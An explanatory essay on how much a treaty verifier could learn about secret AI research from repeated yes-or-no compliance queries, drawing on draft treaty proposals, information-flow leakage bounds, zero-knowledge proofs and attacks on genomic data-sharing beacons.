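# How much a treaty verifier learns from repeated yes-or-no questions about secret AI research

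## What would a treaty verifier ask about secret AI research, and what is there to hide?

Several proposals for an international AI agreement would limit both research and the computing power that companies may use to train models. A government that signs one will want evidence that its rivals comply, but those rivals have strong commercial and military reasons to keep their research records (code, experiment logs, training data, meeting notes) secret. One way around this conflict is to leave the records where they are and let an outside party ask yes-or-no questions about them.

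The prover is the state or company that holds the records and claims to keep the rules. The verifier asks the questions and has to be convinced that this claim is true, but it may also want the prover's secrets. A compliance query is a question about the records that can be answered only with yes or no, or pass or fail. The transcript is all the questions and answers so far, including refusals. The verifier also learns something about the records from every truthful answer. Leakage is how much the transcript improves the verifier's knowledge of a secret. It is usually measured in bits, and a yes-or-no question yields one bit when both answers were equally likely beforehand.

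### What the treaty would restrict

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley and worry that AI much smarter than people could lead to human extinction. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴.

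Limits on computing power would not work for long on their own. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the number of operations needed to train a model to a given level falls threefold every year. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut that number about 7.2-fold. Article VIII therefore restricts research that would materially advance progress towards superintelligence or undermine verification. The restrictions cover better or much cheaper training methods for general-purpose AI, methods for training outside monitored facilities, advances in making AI chips, and designs for faster or more efficient chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, is not restricted.

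A division of the treaty's technical body would then sort restricted research into prohibited work and controlled work. Controlled work may continue under monitoring, so a lab doing it breaks no rule, but its archive still holds much that a rival would want to read.

To verify compliance, Article IX provides for interviews with researchers, tracking of where they work, and American and Chinese auditors inside selected organisations. It also asks for reports that keep as much sensitive information confidential as possible, and for this the authors point to the compartments and sharing rules of intelligence agencies. But an embedded auditor still sees a great deal, however much the final report leaves out. Yes-or-no queries are meant to let a verifier check compliance while seeing less.

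### Mechanisms that end in a short answer

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 mechanisms that might be used to check such restrictions. Eight target covert projects, twelve target organisations that have declared themselves to the authorities, five target declared chips, and three aim to stop the spread of dangerous AI. Most, such as whistleblowers, search warrants and sting operations, don't produce anything like a yes-or-no answer, but three do or could.

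In AI-assisted code review, an AI system screens all the production and research code of a high-risk organisation, and possibly its experiment logs and research documents, and reports only what is relevant to compliance. Scher's example of a finding is that some code "implements a novel training algorithm". Human inspectors see no proprietary details, but the finding would still help a competitor by revealing that the lab has a new training algorithm.

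In a review for novel methods, developers submit their training runs on large monitored clusters, including the code, and a reviewer checks that every method used is either already known or irrelevant to frontier AI. An automated reviewer could return only a pass or fail. The review is meant to catch methods invented in small hidden labs, on the assumption that the inventors will eventually want a large cluster to exploit them.

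Recordkeeping with disclosure on request is an older and simpler method. The organisation keeps auditable meeting notes, code changes and compute logs, and hands over selected records when inspectors ask. Scher rates this as easier to accept than embedded auditors but weaker as evidence. Inspectors read the records themselves, so they learn more than a short answer unless something filters the records for them. Scher also mentions a variant in which the organisation signs a cryptographic ledger of its code for later audit, which would make it hard to alter the code's history without being noticed.

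These checks cover only organisations that the verifier already knows about. Scher cites an estimate that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s (a standard Nvidia AI chip) for about half of the algorithmic innovations in two well-known models, and he knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. He calls secret data centres the most difficult challenge. Questions about records can't detect them, so such questions can only be part of a verification regime.

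### The path of one query

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working draft by Cankaya, describes how a verifier could ask a question about a record and get an answer while the record stays in place. He assumes the worst case, in which prover and verifier are hostile states with the best hackers in the world and neither trusts the other's chips.

The scheme rests on commitments. A commitment is a fingerprint of a file which the prover hands over in advance. In practice it is a hash, a short string that anyone can compute from the file, that changes completely if one character of the file changes, and that does not let anyone work backwards to the contents. Once the verifier holds the hash, the prover cannot swap in a different file later. (If the contents are easy to guess, a verifier can hash its guesses and compare, so in general a careful prover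 mixes in random data first.)

Cankaya follows a single request to an AI model through the system:

1. A network tap sits on the cable that connects a group of the prover's servers to the outside. It hashes all the traffic that passes, without singling out the request. The hashes go to both parties. The prover recomputes them to make sure that the tap has sent out nothing else, keeps the plaintext, and writes a manifest of what each stretch of hashes contains.
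2. At any later date, the verifier picks some of the hashes and sends a challenge down a one-way optical link.
3. The prover feeds the matching plaintext into the auditing environment, an isolated facility where computers examine plaintext records and from which only an agreed answer leaves. It stands inside the prover's own data centre and holds at least three separate computing systems: one that the prover trusts, one that the verifier trusts, and one from a third party.
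4. Each system reassembles the record, checks it against the hashes and the manifest, and reruns the model to see whether it really produces the recorded output. Then it screens the work against the rules. Was this training or ordinary use? Is the model on the approved list? Does the output show a forbidden use?
5. The systems compare verdicts, and a result leaves only if they agree. Both parties see it. If all is well, the result can consist of nothing more than the hashes that the verifier asked about. If something is wrong, it can point to the hashes of the suspicious data.

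Some audits end early. A missing record, or one that does not match its hash, counts as an outright failure by the prover. A rerun that gives a different output calls for an investigation. So does a disagreement among the systems, and in that case no answer is released. Even these breakdowns reveal information, and Cankaya wants the parties to agree beforehand on how many faults they will tolerate, since someone could cause one on purpose.

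His example is a request to a running model, which the tap records whether or not the prover agrees. Research records are different because a lab writes its own notebooks, and I would take that difference seriously if I were a negotiator.

A commitment lets a verifier check that a notebook has not changed since the day it was hashed, but not that its contents were complete or truthful that day.

### Whether anyone does this yet

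By late November 2026 the United States and China, on which the draft treaty depends, had agreed to nothing of this kind. In September they agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on risks, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. President Trump said of the American lead, "I'm not looking to open it up." At their November meeting in Shenzhen, the two leaders promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*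 (2026) also mentions "minimum guardrails", but this is weak support for anything as specific as a right to question each other's archives. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

Domestic rules do not use such queries either. The analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* that Chinese regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind public AI services, but no independent evaluator has a continuing role inside a lab. In the United States, such a role for outside evaluators has been proposed, but no regulation supports it.

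The designs are at an early stage. Scher and colleagues write that the political will for their treaty does not exist, Scher calls some of his 28 mechanisms unready for use, and Cankaya is still inviting experts to find flaws in his draft. The closest thing to a trial seems to be *Agentic Witnessing*, by Rowstron (2026) at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. He put an AI auditor inside a sealed area of a processor and let it answer questions about a collection of files with only True, False, Unsure or Error. He tried it on the code of 21 published computer science papers, checking five properties of each, such as whether the code implements the system that the paper describes. Rowstron reports that the auditor correctly distinguished matching code from code he had deliberately mismatched. This is encouraging evidence that an AI can answer such questions, but the code was already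 public and he only treated it as private, so the trial put no lab's secrets at risk.

### Six queries and the secrets behind them

The queries below are illustrations, worded to fit rules that Scher, Cankaya and their colleagues propose.

| Compliance query | Source of the rule | Secret it touches |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model on this cluster have fewer parameters than the limit? | Scher's option of allowing only models below a certain size | Parameter count |
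| Did this training run use only approved methods? | Scher and colleagues' check on medium-scale training | Training method |
| Does the model do all its reasoning in text that people can read? | Cankaya's example rule on chains of thought | Latent reasoning |
| Does computer code make up at most 5% of the training data? | Scher's example of a data limit | Data sources and mix |
| Does this experiment log include tests of training across scattered sites? | Article VIII of the draft treaty | Research direction |
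| Is the model that handled this request on the approved list? | Cankaya's example rule on approved models | Existence of unreleased models |

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a verifier can infer a good deal from their count about what the model cost to build and run. In latent reasoning, a model works through a problem in internal numerical states instead of words. Parameter count and the use of latent reasoning are both architecture choices, the design decisions that define a model. A research direction is the set of lines of work that the prover is pursuing. Evidence of it is usually scattered over many records, so a single experiment log gives only a hint.

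Signing a treaty makes some of this disclosure unavoidable. If the treaty bans latent reasoning, the verifier is entitled to learn that the prover does not use it, and confirming compliance reveals that fact. But for the parameter query, the verifier needs to know only whether the model is above or below the treaty's one limit. If the verifier may ask again with a different number, the second answer isn't needed to check compliance, yet it still narrows down the size of the model.

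### Leakage through the answer

Most of Cankaya's engineering guards against theft of the records themselves. A hostile verifier might try to smuggle out weights (the trained values of a model's parameters), code or customer data through a compromised device or a radio signal, so the design uses air gaps, one-way links and mutual checks on every output. Rowstron's prototype can also expose records, because in one of its two modes the auditor sends material to an outside AI company's model for analysis, and that company sees some of the private files.

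Even if all those defences worked perfectly, the answers themselves would still leak information. The system is meant to release true answers, and an air gap cannot stop the verifier from analysing them for as long as it likes.

No realistic number of yes-or-no answers would reveal the weights of a large model, and Rowstron makes the same point about weights and long cryptographic keys. But a single answer can reveal a design secret, such as whether a lab uses latent reasoning. Scher remarks that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge, and Cankaya warns that even single-digit numbers of bits can matter if they escape from the auditing environment. Cankaya is writing about covert channels, but a bit is just as useful to the verifier when it arrives by the permitted route.

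The number of questions makes this worse. Rowstron allows about 40 questions per session, because a hostile verifier could otherwise narrow down a secret one answer at a time. Cankaya expects a working system to screen millions of workloads a day, even with sparse sampling, and considers the statistics useful only with hundreds or thousands of checks per audit period.

Counting the verifier's questions exaggerates the danger. If both sides expect a routine request to pass and it passes, the verifier has learned next to nothing, and a million such answers may add little to the first. The danger depends on how freely the verifier can choose its questions. In Cankaya's design it has quite a lot of freedom, because it can use the manifest to decide which kinds of record to target, the screening software can change, and old records stay open to new questions for as long as the prover stores them.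 A verifier that wants to learn secrets as well as check compliance can use this freedom for adaptive querying, which means choosing each question based on earlier answers, and it would pick questions whose answers it cannot already predict.

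## How much can a series of yes-or-no answers give away?

Information theory, founded by Claude Shannon in 1948, measures how much someone learns from an answer they could partly predict. If the verifier expects a particular answer with probability p, receiving that answer has a surprisal of log₂(1/p) bits. When yes and no are equally likely, either answer carries one bit. When the verifier is 99 per cent sure that a record will pass, a pass carries about 0.015 bits and a fail about 6.6.

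Before it asks, the verifier can work out only an average. It weights the surprisal of each answer by that answer's probability, and the result is the binary entropy of the question:

h(p) = p·log₂(1/p) + (1 − p)·log₂(1/(1 − p))

This function peaks at one bit when p is ½ and falls to zero when the answer is certain. A secret S with many possible values has an entropy too, H(S), which is the average surprisal of learning its value outright. For 64 equally likely values it is 6 bits. Some uncertainty usually remains once the verifier holds the transcript T, and H(S|T) is the average of what remains. The drop from one to the other is the mutual information:

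I(S;T) = H(S) − H(S|T)

Smith, a computer scientist at Florida International University, wrote in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* that by 2009 this drop was becoming the standard definition of leakage in quantitative information flow, the study of how much programs disclose about their secret inputs. He thought the definition was a poor guide to security. His objection applies to treaties too, but the standard definition gives the simplest limit on how much a series of answers can disclose.

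### The ceiling for k answers

Mutual information obeys a chain rule, which Alvim (2011), in *Formal Approaches to Information Hiding*, sets out along with the other standard measures. For answers A₁ to A_k it reads:

I(S; A₁,…,A_k) = I(S; A₁) + I(S; A₂ | A₁) + … + I(S; A_k | A₁,…,A_k₋₁)

Each term is the information one more answer gives a verifier that already knows the earlier ones. A yes-or-no answer has at most one bit of entropy, so each term is at most one bit and k answers leak at most k bits. This limit holds even if the verifier uses earlier answers to choose its next question, because the formula already accounts for those answers. Repeating a question about an unchanged record adds zero bits.

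The most a query can leak depends on the number of possible outcomes, including refusals. If the prover may answer yes, answer no or refuse, each query can leak up to log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. Rowstron's auditor had four possible replies, so each question could leak up to two bits, and a session of 40 questions up to 80 bits.

Smith wanted a measure that speaks directly to an attacker's chance of guessing the secret. He defines the vulnerability of a secret as the probability of its likeliest value, V(S), because a sensible attacker with one guess would pick that value. After a transcript, the average chance of success is

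V(S|T) = Σ_t max_s P(s)·P(t|s)

with one term for each possible transcript t. Since P(t|s) is a probability and can't exceed 1, no term can exceed V(S). There are at most 2^k transcripts of k yes-or-no answers, so the chance of guessing the secret rises at most 2^k-fold. Smith proves that if all values of the secret are equally likely and the same records always produce the same answers, the rise equals the number of possible transcripts.

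If a verifier's best guess has a one-in-a-million chance of being right, ten answers can raise that chance to at most about one in a thousand. After twenty answers, the bound offers no protection, because 2²⁰ is more than a million. A random 128-bit cryptographic key is much safer, because even after forty answers the chance of guessing it is at most one in 2⁸⁸.

### Three searches

How close a verifier gets to the ceiling depends on its questions. The searches that follow are illustrations with invented numbers.

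Suppose a lab's main project is one of 64 research directions, all equally likely. The verifier asks whether the project is in the first half of the list, then halves the remaining 32 in the same way, and so on until one direction is left after six questions. A verifier that can only name one direction at a time ("Is it number 17?") usually needs many more questions. The table shows its chance of guessing correctly after each question.

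| Questions asked | Halving the list | Naming one direction at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% |
| 2 | 6% | 5% |
| 3 | 13% | 6% |
| 4 | 25% | 8% |
| 5 | 50% | 9% |
| 6 | 100% | 11% |

Smith points out that k questions that each halve the possible secrets can sort them into 2^k groups, while k questions that each ask about one particular secret can sort them into only k + 1. The first question of either kind doubles the chance of a correct guess, so his own measure gives both one bit. This worried him, because the leakage of a single question poorly predicts how much a sequence of such questions will leak.

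In the second search, the secret is a model's parameter count, which the verifier knows only to be between 10⁹ and 10¹³. The verifier can search efficiently by halving the range of exponents with each question. Suppose the true count is 300 billion. The verifier asks whether the count exceeds 10¹¹ (yes), 10¹² (no), 10^11.5 (no) and 10^11.25 (yes). These four answers place it between 178 and 316 billion, a range whose ends differ by less than a factor of two.

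The third search continues to ten questions. Each answer halves the range of exponents again, and after the tenth the upper end is only 0.9 per cent above the lower end. If a treaty lets the verifier choose the threshold, ten questions are therefore enough to reveal the size of the model.

Prior knowledge shortens a search. Suppose hiring and publications lead the verifier to give one of the 64 directions a 50 per cent chance of being the secret one, and to split the rest equally among the other 63. The entropy of the secret is then about 4 bits instead of 6. Alvim explains that entropy is a lower limit on the expected number of yes-or-no questions an attacker needs to pin down a secret. The verifier should ask about the favourite first. Half the time it needs only that question, and otherwise it needs about six more, so the average is about four.

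### Answers that everyone expects

Most compliance checks reveal far less than a halving search does, because both sides expect a pass. If the verifier thinks a fail has a 1 per cent chance, the binary entropy of the question is only 0.08 bits. A thousand such checks could then leak at most about 81 bits, compared with a ceiling of 1,000.

The real figure could be even lower, because the transcript leaks 81 bits only if the uncertainty about each record is independent of the others. If one hidden fact settles all thousand answers, such as whether the lab uses a banned method everywhere, the answers after the first add nothing and the whole transcript leaks 0.08 bits. Some of the uncertainty may also be about hardware faults or clerical errors, which produce surprising answers that reveal nothing about the lab's secrets.

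A prover may not want to rely on the verifier's private odds, since it cannot check them. It can count transcripts instead. Suppose that at most 3 of 1,000 answers depart from the expected one. Then the transcript is fully determined by which answers were the exceptions, and the number of possible transcripts is

1 + 1,000 + 499,500 + 166,167,000 ≈ 167 million

where the terms count the ways to have no exceptions, one, two and three. The base-2 logarithm of 167 million is a little over 27, so the transcript leaks at most about 27 bits, whatever the verifier believed beforehand. One permitted exception would give about 10 bits and ten would give about 78. With none, the answers leak nothing.

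The count also holds for a verifier that chooses each question based on earlier answers. Anyone who knows its plan and the positions of the exceptions can rebuild the whole exchange. The plan and the answers so far determine each question, and the positions of the exceptions show whether each answer was the expected one.

Statisticians arrived at the same argument from a different problem. An analyst who keeps testing ideas against one reserved set of data will gradually tailor them to quirks of that set, even if each test returns only a short verdict. In 2015 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues bounded this damage by counting how many different histories of answers an analyst could receive. In the same year Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt applied similar counting to leaderboards for machine-learning contests, where a contestant sees a new score only if it beats the old one by a clear margin. This rule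 allows few new scores, so there are few possible histories.

A treaty would need some reason to believe the limit of "at most 3" exceptions. The prover could guarantee it by refusing to answer after the third exception, but a cheat could then escape further checks by failing three.

Even 27 bits can reveal a lot, since 6 are enough to pick one of 64 research directions. In the naming search, the verifier collects those 6 bits by asking about 63 of the directions in turn. It expects a no each time and is surprised at most once, but it ends up knowing the direction for certain. An audit with hundreds or thousands of checks, the scale that Cankaya considers useful, would have room for several such searches unless something restricts which questions the verifier can ask.

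### What the permitted questions cannot separate

Restricting the questions can cap leakage no matter how often the verifier asks. The reasoning comes from Köpf and Basin's *An information-theoretic model for adaptive side-channel attacks* (2007), which studies attackers who try to recover a cryptographic key by sending a device chosen messages and observing its behaviour, such as its response time. Each message sorts the possible keys into blocks, with two keys in the same block if the device behaves identically with both. The attacker's observation shows which block holds the true key, and the attacker then picks another message to split that block further. Köpf and Basin represent an attack as a tree, in which each node is the set of keys still possible and each branch is an observation.

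The same model fits a treaty, with designs in place of keys and compliance queries in place of messages. If two designs give the same answer to every permitted query, they stay in the same block and the verifier can never tell them apart. *Quantitative Information Flow and Side Channels* (Bultan, 2021), a lecture at the University of California, Santa Barbara, gives a small example where the secret is 1, 2, 3 or 4 and the attacker has only two possible inputs. One input separates 4 from the rest, and the other separates 1 and 3 from 2 and 4. With both inputs, the attacker can identify 2 or 4 but can't distinguish 1 from 3, however many times it uses them.

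If a treaty permits questions about only one parameter threshold, the verifier can learn whether a model is above or below it but nothing more about the model's size, even with a thousand queries. A closed list of six yes-or-no questions about a fixed archive can leak at most six bits. Such a list is a much firmer limit than a cap on the number of queries, as long as no one can add questions to it.

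Several of the proposed queries can be asked about many items. A lab may have many thousands of experiment logs, and a question about "this experiment log" can be asked about each one, so a verifier has many chances to detect a research direction that leaves traces across the archive. The answer to a query can also change when the list it relies on changes. Suppose a lab submits a training run for review, and the query is whether the run used only approved methods. The run fails in March. In April the treaty body adds one newly published technique to the approved list, reviewers repeat the same query on the same run, and it passes. The verifier now knows that the lab was using that technique.

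Negotiators could test a draft list of permitted questions before they sign it. Köpf and Basin show how to compute a system's resistance, which they define as the attacker's expected uncertainty after n steps of the best possible attack. The exact calculation quickly becomes impossible. For 64 directions, 100 permitted questions and six steps, the number of operations grows with 100 to the 64th power. A greedy version, in which the simulated attacker always picks the question that helps most next, needs about 5 million operations for the same case. A real verifier could do at least as well as the greedy one, so a draft list that fails this test is unsafe, but one that passes may still have a weakness that the greedy version missed.

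It would also help if the verifier could not choose which records to ask about, but this is a weaker protection than a closed list. Backes and Köpf (2008), in *Formally Bounding the Side-Channel Leakage in Unknown-Message Attacks*, analysed message-blinding, a common defence in which a device scrambles its input so that an attacker doesn't know what it is working on. They found that blinding slows the leak but that the attacker still gets the complete information eventually. Drawing records by lottery would probably work the same way. The verifier would waste many queries on dull records, but over a long enough treaty it would reach the interesting ones. (Random errors in the answers would slow it as well, at some cost in accuracy.)

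### Records that change

The six-bit limit for six questions holds only while the archive stays the same. A working lab adds to its archive every day, and a verifier that repeats a question learns when the answer changed.

Suppose the verifier asks once a week for a year whether the archive contains any log of training across scattered sites. The first 30 answers are no and the rest are yes. A single question would have shown whether such work existed, but the series also shows that it began in the thirty-first week. There are 53 possible transcripts, one for each week in which the work could have begun and one for a year without it, so the series can leak up to 5.7 bits. A rival could compare the starting date with the lab's hiring, its chip purchases or the publication of a paper, and work out what prompted the project.

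In Cankaya's design, the hashes that prevent the prover from changing old records also let the verifier ask about those records later. If each hash carries a date, the verifier can ask whether such a log existed by the end of June, then by the end of March or September depending on the answer, and find the week it began with six questions.

*Quantifying Information Flow for Dynamic Secrets* (2014), by Piotr Mardziel, Alvim and two colleagues, measures leakage about how a secret changes as well as about its current value. For a treaty, a rough upper limit on leakage is the number of permitted questions multiplied by the number of times the archive changes between rounds of questions. If the archive changes every month, six questions repeated monthly could leak up to 72 bits in a year.

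A further complication is that a lab may change its research because of the answers. If a query fails and the lab drops the project, later records depend on earlier answers, and ordinary mutual information mixes up the two directions of influence. Alvim proposes to use directed information instead, a measure that the information theorist James Massey introduced in 1990. For records S₁, S₂ and so on, and answers A₁, A₂ and so on, it adds up

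I(S₁,…,S_t ; A_t | A₁,…,A_t₋₁)

over all the times t. Each answer counts only for what it reveals about records that existed when it was given. Alvim argues that influence in the other direction, from answers to later secrets, is a feature of the system and should not count as leakage. That makes sense for an auction, one of his examples, where later bids respond to earlier ones. A lab might be less relaxed about it, since a verifier that knows how the lab reacts to a failed check can predict some of its next moves.

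### Verifiers who pool their answers

The draft treaty would create a coalition, so more than one government may question the same lab. By the chain rule, if one verifier gets k answers and another gets m, together they can learn at most k + m bits. A limit on each verifier therefore doesn't set a limit for the coalition as a whole. Rowstron's cap of about 40 questions per session has the same weakness, because three verifiers with one session each could ask about 120 questions in total.

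Pooling answers can also expose a secret that neither verifier has learned anything about alone. Suppose a lab runs one model on each of two clusters, and each model is equally likely to use latent reasoning or not, independently of the other. The lab wants to hide whether the two models match in this respect. Verifier A asks whether the first model uses latent reasoning, and verifier B asks the same about the second. Each answer alone leaves the chance of a match at 50 per cent, so each verifier has learned zero bits about the secret. If they combine their answers, they know for certain whether the models match.

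A prover that calculates the leakage about one secret separately for each verifier could therefore get zero every time, even though the verifiers could learn the secret by combining their answers. It has to treat everyone who might share information as a single verifier with a single transcript. *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (2016) provides bounds on the leakage of combined systems, but the prover can use them only if it knows which answers to combine. Governments don't usually announce their intelligence-sharing arrangements, and a former partner can pass on an old transcript at any time.

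### What a zero-knowledge proof leaves in the open

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method for convincing a verifier that a claim is true while revealing nothing beyond what the claim itself reveals. A lab might use one to prove that its model has fewer than 10¹¹ parameters without giving anyone access to the model. This could remove much of the risk that weights or code leak during an audit.

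A zero-knowledge proof does not stop the answers themselves from leaking information. The lab could attach a perfect zero-knowledge proof to each of the ten threshold answers, and the verifier would still know the parameter count to within 1 per cent. The verifier also draws a conclusion if the lab fails to prove a claim that an honest lab could prove.

Zero-knowledge proofs may not work for some compliance queries. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) studied checks that depend on an outside source of answers, such as an expert's judgment or a laboratory test, which they call an oracle. They proved that in general no zero-knowledge proof exists for such checks, even if the verifier may spend far longer than the original computation took. In their drug example, a company claims that a secret molecule passes a set of tests, and a partner wants to confirm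 the results with the laboratory. To do so, the partner must submit the molecule's structure, which is the secret.

A question such as "Is this training method novel?" could run into the same difficulty, because a verifier that consults its own expert has to describe the method to that expert. Counting parameters or checking a model against an approved list is an ordinary computation, and Chiesa and colleagues cite existing systems that audit private models this way.

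They also found a way around the obstacle, which is to have the oracle add a digital signature to each answer. Every check of this kind can then have a zero-knowledge proof, given one standard cryptographic assumption. The lab privately gets signed answers from the expert acting as oracle and proves that they support its claim. The expert still sees the method, and both sides must trust the expert to sign only honest answers, so two hostile states would have to agree on a person or machine for the role.

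### Where an average in bits misleads

Smith objected to mutual information because it is an average, and he illustrated the problem with two programs. Both take a long random secret, say 128 bits. The first program prints the whole secret if its last three bits are all zero, which happens one time in eight, and otherwise prints the number 1. The second always prints the last 17 bits. Measured by mutual information, the first leaks about 16.2 bits and the second leaks 17, so the second looks slightly worse. But an attacker who watches the first program learns the entire secret one time in eight, while an attacker who watches the second has one chance in 2¹¹¹ of guessing the rest. Under Smith's own measure, the first program leaks about 125 bits.

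A verification regime can easily work like the first program. In Cankaya's scheme, a routine pass reveals almost nothing, while a failed audit can identify the hashes of the suspicious data. An AI reviewer of code might go further and describe what it found. Either would look almost harmless if its disclosures were averaged over a year of passes. To set an upper limit on what the verifier could learn, the parties have to count every report that a failure could produce, because one permitted paragraph of explanation can hold far more information than a year of yes-or-no answers.

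The average is also calculated from the point of view of the verifier, which doesn't know the answer yet, while the prover does. If the verifier thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a lab uses latent reasoning, the question has a binary entropy of 0.08 bits. A lab that doesn't use it gives away almost nothing by answering, but a lab that does knows beforehand that its answer will reveal 6.6 bits. Labs with unusual designs therefore have much more to lose from a seemingly routine question than the average suggests, and they are likely to be the labs with secrets worth protecting.

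Some bits also matter more than others. An archive might hold 20 independent yes-or-no secrets, of which 19 are trivial and one is whether the lab uses latent reasoning. An answer about latent reasoning would leak only one bit in 20, or 5 per cent of the total, but it would reveal the only secret that mattered. Alvim, Andre Scedrov and Fred Schneider addressed this problem in their 2014 paper *When Not All Bits Are Equal*.

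A more general measure, g-leakage, allows for such differences. It uses a gain function g(w, s), which gives the attacker's gain from guess w when the true secret is s. The attacker picks the guess with the highest expected gain, and the leakage is the logarithm of the factor by which seeing the transcript increases that expected gain on average. Smith's measure is the special case in which a correct guess is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. In the example of 20 secrets, if the gain function counts only knowledge of latent reasoning, the answer about it leaks one bit and the other 19 answers combined leak none.

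Choosing the gain function requires knowing what the prover's secrets are worth, and only the prover knows that. Writing those values into a treaty would show the verifier where to look. The prover can instead do the calculation in private and use the result to decide which questions to resist during negotiations.

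## What have attackers learned from real systems that answer only yes or no?

No treaty verifier has yet questioned a research archive, so evidence about how much a determined questioner can learn comes from other systems. Genome databases and servers that check the format of encrypted messages have given strangers yes-or-no answers for years, and researchers have attacked both. Researchers have also worked out parts of the design of AI models by querying them, although each reply contained far more than one bit.

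### Finding a person in a genome collection

A beacon is a web service that reports whether any genome in a collection has a given variant, which is a particular version of the DNA at a place where people differ. For example, a user can ask whether any genome has the letter A at position 100,735 on chromosome 3, and the beacon answers only yes or no. The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health (GA4GH), which sets standards for sharing genetic data, created the project to see whether institutions would share data in such a simple form. It expected the answers to reveal something about the people in a collection. According to *Addressing Beacon re-identification attacks* (Raisaro, Tramèr and colleagues, 2017), GA4GH judged this risk acceptable because the interface allowed very little, each collection pooled many genomes, and an attacker would already need a lot of the target's genetic data.

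The attacker is trying to learn whether a particular person is in a genetic collection. Some collections cover a single condition, so membership can reveal a diagnosis. The Transmitter's *Some genetic repositories may put private details at risk* gives the example of the Simons Simplex Collection, which gathers families with one autistic child. Anyone an attacker finds there either has autism or has a relative who does.

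*Privacy Risks from Genomic Data-Sharing Beacons* (Shringarpure and Bustamante, 2015) showed that yes-or-no answers are enough to tell whether a person's genome is in a collection. The attacker has a copy of the target's genome, asks whether the collection contains variants that the target carries, and counts the yeses. A likelihood-ratio test then compares how probable those answers would be with and without the target in the collection. If the target is in it, every answer should be yes, apart from sequencing errors; otherwise, a yes can come only from someone else who carries the same variant.

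A yes is therefore stronger evidence when the variant is rare. Suppose a variant sits on a fraction f of the population's chromosomes, and a collection holds N people with two copies each. The chance that the collection gives a yes without the target is

1 − (1 − f)^(2N)

and each yes multiplies the odds that the target is present by one divided by this number. A single no rules the target out, provided that neither copy of the genome contains an error.

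Shringarpure and Bustamante's test ignored the frequencies of individual variants and used only the number of yes answers. In simulations, it needed 5,000 queries to find someone among 1,000 people. It needed 250 for a collection of 65, and 1,000 to detect a genome in a beacon that was already online. They estimated that the autism collection would take nearly 35,000.

Raisaro and colleagues improved the attack by asking about the target's rarest variants first. In a hypothetical collection of 1,000 people, a variant found on 1 chromosome in 100 will almost always produce a yes, whether or not the target is included, so there is no point in asking about it. A variant found on 1 in 1,000 produces a yes 86 per cent of the time even if the target is absent, so it takes 21 yeses in a row to bring the chance of getting them all by coincidence below 5 per cent. With variants found on 1 in 10,000,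 two yeses are enough to meet that threshold.

The team tried this on a beacon of 251 Europeans, allowing a false alarm for 5 per cent of non-members. An attacker who knew how common each variant was among Europeans identified every member they looked for with three queries. Even with frequencies from East Asian people, the worst match tested, 36 queries were enough.

The attacker could have predicted the answers to most of the 5,000 queries in the original attack, and choosing better questions eliminated most of those queries.

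### What the beacon defences cost

Raisaro and colleagues tested three defences, all of which make some answers false. The simplest is to answer yes only when at least two people in the collection share the variant. This stopped the attack almost completely, but about 40 per cent of the variants in their test beacon belonged to only one person, so researchers who asked about those got a false no. A milder version gives a false no for a random 15 per cent of such variants. It made only 6 per cent of answers false, but the attacker still succeeded up to about 35 per cent of the time.

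Their third defence is a budget. Each user starts with an allowance of −ln p for every genome in the collection, where p is the smallest chance of coincidence that the user may ever reach. With p at 0.05, the allowance is about 3.0. Whenever a genome contributes to a yes, the beacon deducts

−ln(1 − (1 − f)^(2N))

from that user's allowance for that genome. If the allowance is too small to cover the cost, the beacon works out its answer as though the genome were not there. A user who repeats a question gets the old answer at no charge. The budget works because independent probabilities multiply and their logarithms add, so the amount a user has spent on a person is the strength of the evidence that the user has gathered about that person.

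To see how the scheme would affect honest users, the team simulated queries based on 12 weeks of logs from a public genetics website. Users lost nothing in their first 2,000 queries. But the scheme assumes that every user has proved their identity, holds only one account and does not collude with others.

In 2016 a competition scored defences against the frequency-based attack on a beacon of 500 genomes. Under the rules described in *A community effort to protect genomic data sharing, collaboration and outsourcing* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2017), a defence had to stop the attacker from detecting more than 60 per cent of members, and the entry that gave the most correct answers won. The winners, from Vanderbilt University, chose which answers to falsify by solving an optimisation problem instead of picking them at random. Their beacon answered 160,000 queries, 11.5 per cent of them wrongly,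 and left the attacker unable to detect members. The organisers did not use per-person budgets as a baseline because they assumed that the beacon kept no record of who had asked what.

Oliveira, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026), in *The Portuguese Beacon*, describe a national beacon that does keep such records. They write that it is the first to protect its members with an algorithm of this kind. It applies budgets only to users without permission to see a dataset. In simulated attacks on 100 people, with p set to 0.1, attackers made 20 queries on average, with a range of 1 to 52, before the beacon hid the target from them.

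The budgets restricted honest researchers much more than the 2017 simulation had suggested. Oliveira and colleagues simulated 100 researchers who asked about random variants until the beacon first left someone out of an answer.

| People in the dataset | Average queries before the first person was left out | Researchers who got no complete answer at all |
|---|---|---|
| 2,504 | 1.7 | 30% |
| 10,000 | 5.0 | 10% |
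| 25,000 | 8.3 | 2% |
| 100,000 | 32.5 | 0% |

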